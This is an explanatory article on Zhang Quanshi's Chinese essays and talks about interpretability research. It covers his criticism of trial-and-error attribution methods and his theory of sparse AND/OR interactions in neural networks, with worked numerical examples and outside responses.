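# Zhang Quanshi's Chinese-language essays and talks on the state of interpretability research

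## Who is Zhang Quanshi, and what has he written for Chinese readers?

Zhang Quanshi (张拳石, or Quanshi Zhang on his English papers) is a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He works on interpretability, also called explainable AI, which tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it gives a particular output. Zhang thinks researchers have designed most of the field's methods by trial and error, and that the field needs a first-principles explanation, one derived from stated axioms that accounts for many facts about networks at once. He and his students publish their research in English, mostly at international conferences, and also explain it in Chinese through talks, posts on the website Zhihu and articles on the technology site Synced.

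### Networks, scores and masks

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network that sorts photographs receives each one as a list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its own parameters, adds up the products, often replaces a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The next layer does the same with the results it receives, and so on until the last layer gives a score for each category, such as "cat" or "dog". During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the right answers over many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

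No one writes down what a cat looks like at any stage. Engineers can inspect every parameter of the finished network, but this helps them very little, because a single parameter rarely means anything by itself. This is why people often call neural networks black boxes.

One widely used remedy is an attribution method, a procedure that scores how much each part of an input contributes to the network's output. *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang co-wrote, covers fourteen of the many such methods. A Chinese-language tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, applies an attribution method to a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The network labels the picture correctly, but the high scores fall more on the water cannons and jets than on the boat itself. In the tutorial, this leads to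 the question of how the network would label a fireboat with no jets of water.

Other attribution methods hide, or mask, parts of the input and observe how the output changes. Duan Xueming (段学明, 2024) described the procedure in *DNN中的理论可解释性* ("Theoretical interpretability in DNNs", a DNN being a deep neural network), slides for a seminar at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Duan divides the input into variables, such as the words of a sentence, then chooses a set S of words to keep and replaces every other word with a neutral baseline value. The network's output on this masked sample is the value of the set, written v(S). Duan's example, "He is a green hand", has five words and therefore 2⁵ = 32 masked versions, from the full sentence to one in which every word is replaced, while a twenty-word sentence has over a million.

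To turn these outputs into one score per word, Duan uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the participants. Duan's example is a job for three people. Alone they would earn 8, 4 and 2. The first and second together earn 20, the first and third 8, the second and third 12, and all three 30. Each person's Shapley value is the amount they add to the earnings when people join one at a time, averaged over the six possible orders. The first person adds 8, 8, 16, 18, 6 and 18, an average of about 12.3. The second also averages about 12.3 and the third about 5.3, which accounts for the whole 30. The second person earns half as much as the first when working alone, but makes up for it by working better with the third. The attribution method does the same calculation with words instead of people and the network's output instead of earnings.

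All of this depends on the baseline being neutral, which is hard to establish. A black square hides part of a photograph, but the network may also process it as a black object. Zhang's group has returned to the problem more than once. dblp's *Quanshi Zhang*, his entry in a large computer science bibliography, lists a 2021 preprint on learning baseline values and a 2023 conference paper on whether the absence of a variable can be represented faithfully at all. In 2024, Duan still described the best way of masking as a matter for further thought.

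### From computer vision to a laboratory in Shanghai

Zhang received his first degree, in machine intelligence, from Peking University in 2009. He then earned a master's degree (2011) and a doctorate (2014) at the University of Tokyo, where he says in a short biography that he studied under Ryosuke Shibasaki. His papers with Shibasaki are about finding recurring patterns in visual data and, in one case, predicting how people move after a natural disaster. In 2014 he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, for four years of postdoctoral work under Song-Chun Zhu, a specialist in computer vision. There he began working on neural networks, trying to represent what a vision network has learned as a graph of object parts.

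Shanghai Jiao Tong University then hired him as an associate professor at its John Hopcroft Center for computer science. In an early profile there, *Quanshi Zhang*, he said he aimed either to train interpretable models from the start or to convert the knowledge in an existing network into a hierarchy that people can read. He also hoped that interpretable features would transfer better between tasks and so let networks learn from less data. His group is now called the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning.

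### Zhihu and Synced

Zhihu (知乎) is a large Chinese question-and-answer site where users also publish essays. Posts are not peer reviewed before publication, and authors can later rewrite or delete them, so they are unreliable sources to cite. Synced (机器之心, literally "heart of the machine") is a Chinese news site about artificial intelligence that also runs articles by researchers about their own papers.

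Members of Zhang's group treat the two sites as part of publishing a paper. On their homepages, the entry for a paper often links to a Zhihu post, a Synced article or both, beside the link to the paper itself.

| Paper | Year and venue | Zhihu post | Synced article |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* | 2022, ICLR | yes | none listed |
| *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* | 2024, ICLR | yes | none listed |
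| *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions…* (on when a network starts to overfit) | 2024, preprint | yes | yes |
| *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* | 2024, NeurIPS | yes | yes |
| *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* | 2025, preprint | none listed | yes |

The years are those of the papers, since the homepages give neither a date nor an author for the companion pieces. Each paper's first author is a student or junior colleague of Zhang's and may well have written the post too, so we can't assume that every sentence under the group's name on Zhihu is Zhang's own.

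### The webinar of January 2019

Zhang gave an early statement of his views to a Chinese audience on 16 January 2019, in an evening webinar run by VALSE (Vision And Learning SEminar), a Chinese series of online talks. VALSE's announcement, *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019), gives the theme as opening the black box of deep learning. Zhou Bolei, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, spoke first, about a tool for finding which visual concept each unit of a network responds to. Zhang spoke second, and the two then joined a panel with Liu Shixia of Tsinghua University and Liu Risheng of Dalian University of Technology.

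The panel had six questions to discuss. They covered where the field was going, what it was for, where people could apply it and what its greatest challenge was. They also covered some scholars' view that learning systems don't need to be interpretable, and how to measure interpretability scientifically and judge whether an explanation is objective and reliable. Zhang went on to spend years on measurement, but VALSE's page has only links to both speakers' slides and no transcript of the discussion.

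Zhang's slides, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, begin with the issue of trust. In one example, a computer tells a patient that it must operate on his head, and the patient asks why he should let it. The computer answers that one of its filters detected a lesion in one organ and a second filter detected a lesion in another. A filter is a small pattern detector that a vision network slides across an image. In a second example, a car has had an accident, and engineers check its filters until they find one that mistook a river for a road. Such explanations would let people repair a network as well as trust it.

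Zhang then objected that the visualisation techniques of the day showed only the most salient information in a network, whereas the key problem was to explain most of it, say 70 to 90 per cent. He gave a hypothetical example in which 83 per cent of the information represented object parts, 7 per cent represented textures, and 10 per cent could not be explained. He saw no hope of a full and accurate account of a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, because such a network applies a different linear formula in each small region of possible inputs. That slide is headed with the question of whether deep learning is a science or a technology, and the word "Alchemy?" appears at the bottom. The joke is familiar in Chinese, in which engineers call tuning networks 炼丹 (refining elixirs).

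The methods he offered in 2019 were all about images, or very nearly. The first starts from the fact that a single filter may respond to a horse's head and to something unrelated as well. Zhang's program separates these responses into distinct patterns and joins the patterns that regularly occur together, in a stable arrangement, into a graph. With three labelled examples of an object part to go on, the graph cut the errors in locating that part in new pictures by between one third and two thirds. A second method adds a term to the training objective that pushes each filter towards one object part, without anyone having to label the parts. In a third, a separate "explainer" network rebuilds the features of the original through an interpretable track and an ordinary one:

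x = p · x_interpretable + (1 − p) · x_ordinary

Training then maximizes p, the interpretable share. The last method moves working modules between networks, so a network that can outline cats can gain another network's ability to classify birds.

The localisation result is evidence that the graph had picked out something useful. But p is the share that one explainer can rebuild from object parts, and a different explainer could give a different p. The four methods also don't follow from a common starting point. This work was still engineering by the standard Zhang later applied to other people's work.

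### Towards a general theory

The next text, a short article published by Synced, already has the contrast in its title, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模* ("Interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling"). In it Zhang introduces *Towards A Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a paper his team wrote with Microsoft Research Asia. The paper deals with natural language processing (NLP) and no longer with object parts. The conference paper dates from June 2019 and the article describes it as recent, so the article is from about the middle of that year.

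The word "interaction" starts to appear in Zhang's titles on dblp in 2020, first in a July preprint about language and then in two October preprints about networks in general. An interaction is the part of a network's output that is due to a set of input variables jointly and to no smaller set. In Duan's sentence, "green hand" is a likely example, since neither word means a novice on its own. The idea applies to words, image regions or any other variables that one can mask, so it allowed Zhang to move beyond computer vision. In 2021 he and Su Hang, who had chaired the 2019 webinar, were among the editors of the proceedings of a workshop on the theoretical foundations and criticism of explainable AI.

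The change was gradual. Journal versions of the work on interpretable filters and part graphs came out in 2021, and a paper on moving modules between networks came out as late as 2023. Deng, a former postdoctoral researcher under Zhang, divides the subject into semantic explanation, which helps people understand why a network made a certain prediction, and mathematical explanation, which deals with what a network can represent. Zhang's 2019 methods are almost entirely semantic. In the later theory, Zhang tries to provide both kinds of explanation with one set of quantities.

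By January 2024, the ideas were being presented in seminars outside the group. In one seminar, Duan described the ultimate goal of the subject as a first principle that people can prove, measure and verify, and went through the group's mathematics step by step. All seven items in the slides' reference list are papers by Zhang's group, so the slides are good evidence that his programme had readers in China, but no evidence that anyone there had tested it. Later that year, Zhang and his doctoral student Qihan Ren gave a remote talk at Carnegie Mellon University on whether symbolic concepts can faithfully explain the inference logic of a neural network. Readers who don't know Chinese can also turn to Deng's English talk on the same line of work, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*.

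The closest fixed, citable text to the Chinese essays is *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 article with Zhang as last author. It appeared in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a Chinese engineering journal that publishes in English, where Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu had published a survey of visual interpretability in 2018. One of the journal's websites lists the article under "Personal View" and the other under "Regular Papers". The first label fits better, since Zhou and colleagues complain that "most explanation methods are designed in an empirical manner" and propose interactions as a candidate for the missing first principles. They grant that the problem is still open.

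## What do the essays say is wrong with interpretability research, and who agrees?

Zhang complains that interpretability researchers design most explanation methods by trial and error, that nobody can check one method's results against another's, and that explanations in human concepts have no link to the mathematics of how networks perform. The first complaint was already in the title of his 2019 article for Synced, and he set out all three in slides for a conference tutorial on explainable AI (XAI), *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* (2020). The 2025 article by Zhou and colleagues starts from the same dissatisfaction.

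### Methods designed by trial and error

Zhang calls many explanations produced by attribution methods "heuristic technologies, rather than science". The inventor of such a method often starts with a hunch about what makes part of an input matter, for example that a pixel matters if a small change to it changes the output a lot. The inventor then turns the hunch into a formula, tries it on some photographs and checks whether the highlighted areas look sensible.

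A picture judged by eye can look sensible for the wrong reason. Zhang points out that many attribution pictures resemble the output of edge detection, a simple operation that traces the outlines in any photograph and needs no trained network. The outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the label "dog", but an edge detector would draw the same outline even if the network had learned nothing. He takes the comparison from a 2018 paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One test in that paper replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones and checks whether the picture changes.

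Ren, Zhang and colleagues extend the complaint to the "concepts" that researchers look for inside networks. In their 2024 conference slides for *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, they write that many earlier definitions of a concept rest on "intuition and empirical observation".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the next core problem is whether a first-principles explanation of a network exists. They propose interactions as a candidate for four reasons. Interactions have a system of axioms. They account for several facts about networks, such as how well a network copes with new inputs and how easily small, deliberate changes to an input can fool it. They show what many trial-and-error methods have in common, and they describe how a network changes during training. The last three reasons concern how much the theory explains, so on this view axioms alone don't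 make an explanation a first principle.

The word "most" in the complaint is important, because some attribution methods had axioms long before Zhang's theory. The Shapley value dates from 1953, and Zhang lists it among the strict methods. He also notes that it leaves open which baseline to use for masked variables and how to divide the input into variables. The axioms don't cover either choice, so researchers have to rely on judgement.

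### Two rankings of the same input

The example of the three workers in Duan's slides also works for three words in a sentence if the earnings stand for a network's score on each masked version. One simple attribution method keeps one word, masks the other two and records the score. Another masks only one word and records how far the score falls from 30.

| Method | First word | Second word | Third word |
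|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only this word | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Mask only this word | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 12.3 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

The first word matters most if we keep one word at a time, the second matters most if we mask one word at a time, and the Shapley value gives the two equal scores. None of these results is wrong, because keeping a word measures what it does alone, while masking it measures what the sentence loses without it.

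Duan's case for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole result.
- Participants who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- A participant who never affects the others gets what they would earn alone.
- If two jobs are combined, each person's shares from the two add up.

This answers the question for anyone who wants all four. But for an editor who can delete only one word and wants to know how much the score will fall, the numbers from masking single words are the right ones.

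With real networks it is harder to work out why methods disagree. Zhang's slides show the results of six methods for one input side by side, under the heading "Explanation results conflict with each other". He says the methods have "only self-consistency, no mutuality", meaning that each makes sense on its own terms but doesn't support the others. By contrast, if two thermometers of different design agree, we have some reason to trust both, and if they disagree, we can put them in ice water to see which one is wrong.

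Deng said in April 2025 that researchers have no ground truth for explanations, so they have no known correct answer to check attribution methods against. For example, she said, many popular methods may give exactly the same explanation for the label "cat" as for the label "dog". She added that even a correct picture only identifies a region, and people still don't know which features within it the network uses. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a theoretical paper on these methods, also treats it as unresolved which of them, if any, are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network really does.

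Researchers have invented tests of faithfulness, but the tests also conflict. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) list tests that involve randomizing the network's parameters, disturbing the input or retraining the network. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about it without either making an error.

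### Human concepts and mathematical theory

Zhang's third complaint concerns the gap between semantic and mathematical explanation. From a semantic explanation, a doctor might learn that a network recommends surgery with a score of 0.9, of which 0.2 comes from one organ and 0.1 from another, and the doctor can argue with that. His example for mathematical explanation is a self-driving car that has run safely for a year. The questions are whether its owner should expect an accident once a year or once every ten years, and how engineers could make it safer when they have no accidents to learn from.

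Neither kind of research helps much with the other's questions. An engineer who discovers that a network recognises fireboats by their jets of water still may not know how often it will make mistakes, and a theorist may prove a limit on the number of mistakes without learning which features the network uses. Zhang also objects that such proofs often apply only to networks with very few layers or with infinitely wide ones, and comments that "mathematic proof" is not the same as "understanding". His group was still making this complaint four years later in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), which objects that such theories often reduce each input to a point in an abstract space.

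This is the most distinctive of the three complaints. Many people have noticed that attribution methods disagree, but far fewer expect the same set of quantities to make sense to a doctor and also predict a failure rate. Zhang hasn't shown that a theory must do both. Biologists, for example, explain a disease through its mechanism but estimate its frequency by counting patients.

### Did the essays spread these views?

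The January 2024 seminar at the Beijing Institute of Technology is the clearest case of someone in China repeating Zhang's criticism. Duan, a doctoral student there, divides the subject into five semantic topics and four mathematical ones, all of which match topics in Zhang's 2020 slides. Duan's complaint also matches Zhang's. Duan writes that semantic methods 只能自圆其说,不能相互印证 (each can only justify itself, and they can't corroborate one another), and that mathematical explanations depend on assumptions, provide no semantic explanation and don't form a unified whole.

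Duan also gives practical reasons for wanting provable, measurable first principles. Explaining a network hardly matters in everyday applications, but finance, medicine and the military need reliability. Engineers currently rely on intuition, and because they have no proof that one design is better than another, they run many tests to show it.

Duan's reference list contains only papers from Zhang's group, with no essays and not the 2020 tutorial, so Duan probably got the nine topics from another source. It could have been a talk, a set of slides or a Zhihu post, but Duan's slides don't show which.

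Deng's talk is closer to Zhang's position but is weaker evidence of influence, because she is his co-author and former postdoctoral researcher, and she presented interactions as a finding of "our group". She gave the talk at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, when she was already an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. She complained that explanations rarely help engineers fix a network. Some researchers assume, for instance, that smoother explanations make a network more robust, and she said this assumption lacked theoretical and experimental support.

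Another trace is a reading list on the programmers' site CSDN, *2020年的最新深度学习模型可解释性综述* (2020) ("A survey of the latest work on the interpretability of deep learning models, 2020"). Its compiler, who worked on image processing, started from the homepages of Zhou Bolei and Zhang Quanshi, calling them both 大佬 (big names), and followed references from there until the list had 161 papers. A remark about Zhihu's poor support for tables suggests that the compiler wrote the text for Zhihu, but it still doesn't mention Zhang's posts.

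Audience figures don't show what readers thought. VALSE's announcement of the 2019 webinar has had 6,660 views, while one of the publisher's pages for the 2025 article has had 247 and lists no citations, but the announcement has been online for far longer. Zhang's papers have demonstrably had some influence in China, but there is no direct evidence that his essays changed anyone's mind.

### Agreement from outside Zhang's circle

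The best support for the complaint about trial and error comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues' 2026 ICML position paper. They collected 617 papers on explainability from recent meetings of three main machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

According to these answers, 77 per cent of the papers mainly contributed a new method, and only 11 per cent formally defined what they were trying to achieve. The answers also put the share that tested faithfulness at 56 per cent and the share that included a study with real users at 11 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88 per cent). An error rate of around one in eight barely affects the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it could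 greatly change a figure as low as 11 per cent.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents mentioned attribution methods 24 times, naming 16 different ones. Just over half had chosen their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47 per cent because it was popular. Only 29 per cent cited rigorous research as a reason. When asked about difficulties, 44 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

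The paper doesn't cite Zhang Quanshi. In the blog post *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces the paper to two workshops at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, where the organisers saw a great many new methods and very few applications. He doesn't mention Zhang either. The two groups seem to have reached the same complaint separately, which makes their agreement stronger evidence that the complaint is right. It also means that the paper is not evidence of Zhang's influence.

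The two groups want different things from foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define the problem, make claims that an experiment could refute and test explanations on the people who will use them. In their checklist for new papers, they warn against "axiomatic claims with no evidence", and they also complain of metrics that are mathematically precise but useless in practice. Zhang's theory would have to withstand both criticisms, although Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to help users, not research aimed at understanding networks scientifically.

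### The case for experiments first

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that interpretability does not need a theory yet. Engineers built successful neural networks before anyone could explain why they worked, and interpretability might develop the same way. They reply that the engineers could see their networks improving on agreed tests, whereas explanation methods have no comparable sign of progress. This reply is convincing for attribution methods, but less so for methods that let a researcher change something inside a network and check whether the predicted effect follows.

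Such experiments are common in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by finding the internal features and computations that cause its behaviour. This newer field accounts for 19 per cent of the 617 papers in the survey, and attribution for 18 per cent. Zhang's 2020 slides show conflicts among six methods, but all six are attribution methods, so that part of his criticism doesn't directly apply to mechanistic interpretability.

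Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the newer work is already principled. They reason that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some of the regularities in its training data, and that it forms an internal structure in doing so. This structure is the real reason for the network's outputs, so an explanation has something definite to describe and can be wrong about it.

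They therefore distinguish between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match what happens in the network's layers. The distinction is awkward for Zhang because he calculates interactions from a network's outputs on masked inputs. Two networks that reached identical outputs by different computations would have identical interactions.

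Ayonrinde and Jaburi see interpretability as a natural science that studies mathematical objects. Researchers can read every parameter exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still don't understand the network, so they mainly form and test hypotheses rather than prove theorems. The argument depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn. "Principled" here means having a definite target and making claims that can be proven wrong. Zhang could accept all of this and still ask for general laws.

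Others see the experiments as material for a later theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. Zhang would agree, but the paper also describes the field's discoveries as a useful and growing stock of phenomena for theorists to explain. Ziming Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, a blog post on what he calls the physics of AI, also wants to begin by recording phenomena, preferably in very small networks. He warns that more mathematical rigour often means less faithfulness to reality, and reports that some people already regard interpretability as mathematics that is "rigorous but useless".

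A precise theory can be useless. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives the extreme example of a complete list of a network's inputs, parameters and intermediate results. The list accounts perfectly for everything the network does, but it contains no general principle that anyone could apply elsewhere. To meet this objection, Zhang needs an account that is much shorter than the network's own formula and still helps us understand other networks.

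## What theory does Zhang offer instead, and how does it work?

Zhang proposes writing a network's output on a given input as a sum of interactions, each belonging to one set of input variables. The sum is useful only if it has few terms, so his group has spent several years trying to prove that a few interactions account for nearly everything a network does with an input.

### AND interactions

Take a sentence with three words, a, b and c, and let v be a single number that measures the network's confidence. Zhang's group usually uses the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to it. Suppose the network produces these outputs on the eight masked versions of the sentence:

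| Unmasked words | Output v | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 7 | 4 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 3 |

Word a alone produces 1 and word b alone produces 2, but together they produce 7. The extra 4 is the interaction of a and b. All three words produce 10. The smaller sets account for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of that, and the remaining 3 is the interaction of all three. Adding c to a changes nothing, so the interaction of a and c is 0.

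The general formula is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi published in a 1963 paper on bargaining:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the sum runs over every subset T of S. We start with the output for the whole set, subtract the outputs for sets with one variable fewer, add those with two fewer, and so on. For all three words this gives 10 − 7 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 3. The 3 is also how much c increases the extra effect of having a and b together. With c masked, a and b together add 4 more to the output than they add separately. With c visible, they add 10 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 7 more.

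This is an AND interaction because its effect appears only when every variable in the set is present. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "It is raining cats and dogs!". The last four words jointly push a network towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes the effect. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, which is four here.

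Each word's Shapley value can be calculated directly from the interactions. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. Word a therefore gets 1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 4, word b gets 2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 5, and word c gets 3/3 = 1. The interactions contain more information than these scores because they also show that c matters only when a and b are both present.

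The first two workers in Duan's example earn different amounts alone but still tie, because the first has an interaction of −2 with the third, while the second's interaction with the third is 6.

### OR interactions

Sometimes one word can do the work of another. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative. An OR interaction has its full effect when at least one of its variables is present and disappears only when all of them are missing. The formula is the same calculation with the roles of masked and unmasked variables reversed:

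I_or(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T)

N is the set of all variables, so v(N∖T) is the output when only the variables in T are masked.

AND interactions can also describe OR behaviour, but they need more terms. "Boring or disappointing" becomes an effect for "boring", an equal effect for "disappointing", and a negative effect for the pair, so that the effect isn't counted twice when both words appear. The number of terms roughly doubles with each further alternative. For a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches, a single OR interaction replaces a very long list of AND interactions.

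To use both kinds, Zhang's group splits the output on each masked sample into an AND part, 0.5 · v(T) + γ(T), and an OR part, 0.5 · v(T) − γ(T). The number γ(T) is adjustable. The group then computes the AND interactions from the first part and the OR interactions from the second, which gives

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ_{S⊆T, S≠∅} I_and(S) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S)

The first sum contains the AND interactions whose variables are all visible, and the second contains the OR interactions with at least one visible variable.

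### Why a perfect match is not evidence

The last formula expresses universal matching, which holds for any function. Three words give eight outputs, and we have eight numbers to match them, v(∅) and seven AND interactions. We can work these out one at a time, starting with the smallest sets, and there is always exactly one solution. Eight random numbers in the second column of the table would have matched just as well. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat universal matching as a guarantee that lets them regard interactions, roughly, as the patterns a network uses for inference.

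OR interactions make matching even easier, because the formula holds for every choice of γ. If we assign the whole output in the example to the OR part, the single words get 8, 9 and 3, the pairs get −7, −3 and −3, and the three words together get 3. These effects also add up to 10 and match all the other outputs. Chen and colleagues accept that matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" that the extracted interactions are faithful.

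The empirical evidence for the theory has to come from sparsity because, unlike matching, sparsity can fail. The AND version of the example needs four effects and the OR version needs seven. Duan's three workers need all seven AND interactions. Ren and colleagues describe several kinds of network output that have no sparse AND description, including random noise, a periodic function, and an output that depends only on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even. In the last case, every possible interaction has an effect. If a few dozen interactions reproduce a thousand outputs of a real network, we have learned something about that network that we couldn't have known from the algebra.

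### The 2023 proof

Ren and colleagues proved that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M variables.
- The network's average output rises as more variables become visible.
- The average doesn't collapse under masking. With m′ visible variables it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m, for some positive constant p.

The proof averages the output over all masked samples with the same number of visible variables. Each average depends only on the total effect of each order, not on how that total is divided among individual interactions. The second and third conditions bound the averages, which in turn bounds the totals. For n variables, the total for each order grows no faster than n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term.

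A small total effect can come from many interactions, because a hundred effects of +5 and a hundred of −5 add up to zero. The bound therefore includes a cancellation coefficient, η, which is the total effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects. The three pairs of workers in Duan's example have interactions of 8, −2 and 6, so their η is 12/16, or 0.75. The bound gets weaker as η approaches zero.

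To test the conditions, the group took 1,000 sentences, chose ten words from each, and ran three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on the masked versions. The average output rose steadily for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Out of a possible 1,024 interactions per sentence, the models had about 29, 51 and 30 that were at least 5 per cent as large as the largest one. The theoretical bounds were much looser, at 184 to 293.

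Sentences that broke the second condition still had only 43 to 80 interactions on average, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity. The first condition hardly mattered in this test because the group set M to 9, which with ten words excludes only the interaction involving all ten.

### The 2026 version

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replaced these conditions with two criteria and extended the argument to OR interactions. The average output must still rise as more variables become visible. It must also rise smoothly, which means that the gain from one more variable can't change abruptly:

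|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

Here v̄(k) is the average output with k visible variables, rescaled to keep the full output below 1, and C is a constant. In the three-word example, the averages before rescaling are 0, 1, 3.3 and 10, so the successive gains are 1, 2.3 and 6.7. The criterion limits the differences between those gains.

The number of noticeable interactions is then at most

U = M / (η · ε)

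In this formula, M, which earlier stood for the maximum order, is the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of order-by-order totals that reproduce the averages to within an error of ε. An interaction counts as noticeable if its size exceeds the same ε. Zhang and his co-authors have no general formula for M, so they computed it for 10,000 random sequences of averages under each combination of settings.

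They also have no theoretical value for η, so they measured it. The mean was 0.376 for language models, where η exceeded 0.1 in over 96.6 per cent of samples, and 0.247 for image networks, where it exceeded 0.1 in over 86.9 per cent. An η of 0.1 makes the bound ten times as large as it would be without cancellation, and η was lower still for up to one image in eight. Measuring η also requires the individual interactions, so nobody can use the bound to predict how sparse a new network will be before extracting them. The bound is better seen as an explanation of sparsity that researchers have already observed.

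The direct measurements are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues tested image networks, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a network that classifies 3D shapes. With nine or ten variables per input, the average number of noticeable interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, and model size made little difference. The hundred largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked samples with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

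The paper compares these counts with the 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions among ten variables. It is fairer to compare them with the 1,024 outputs that the interactions have to explain. A hundred interactions is about a tenth of that number, which is still a large reduction.

### Choosing a baseline

Interactions depend on the baseline, just as attribution scores do. Suppose a different baseline raised the output for word a alone from 1 to 3 and left the other seven outputs unchanged. With the same network, the interaction of a would rise to 3, that of a and b would fall to 2, that of a and c would fall from 0 to −2, and the three-word interaction would rise to 5.

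The group's choices vary with the type of input. Cheng and colleagues replace part of an image with the average colour of all the images and replace a word with a special mask token. Zhang and colleagues replace features in an early layer of an image network, and mask part of a three-dimensional object by moving that part's points to the object's centre. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that interpretation methods generally ignore the baseline and that this often makes their results imprecise or wrong.

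In its 2023 conference paper on absent variables, Zhang's group looked for the baseline that makes the interactions sparsest, as Ren and colleagues report. This at least replaces an arbitrary choice with a rule. But if researchers choose a baseline because it gives sparse results, that sparsity is no longer independent evidence for the theory.

### The cost of 2ⁿ masked samples

An exact calculation needs the network's output on every masked sample, and each added variable doubles the number of samples. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) therefore describes exhaustive extraction as infeasible for real prompts and analyses only selected words. For images, Zhang and colleagues divide a layer's features into 25 blocks, choose the ten most active, and leave the other fifteen visible throughout. An interaction between a chosen block and one of those fifteen then looks like an effect of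 the chosen block alone.

Researchers can also merge variables. In the same paper, the test of the two criteria on image networks merges the 25 blocks into 13, mostly in pairs. But merging can change how much credit each variable gets. If we treat a and b in the example as one variable, it has an effect of 7 and an interaction of 3 with c. Dividing that interaction equally gives 8.5 to the merged variable and 1.5 to c, whereas before the merge a and b had 9 between them and c had 1. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang analyse such conflicts through AND and OR interactions and extend the Shapley value to groups of variables. This helps to explain the conflict, but researchers still have to decide which variables to merge.

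Researchers outside the group have found a better way to reduce the computation. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that interactions are sparse and choose masks so that a decoding algorithm, of the kind used to correct errors in transmitted data, can find the important ones. This works for inputs with around 1,000 variables. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth of that. They noticed that when a large set of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too, so they trained decision trees to imitate the network and read the interactions off the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms were enough to keep the accuracy of the trees' full description.

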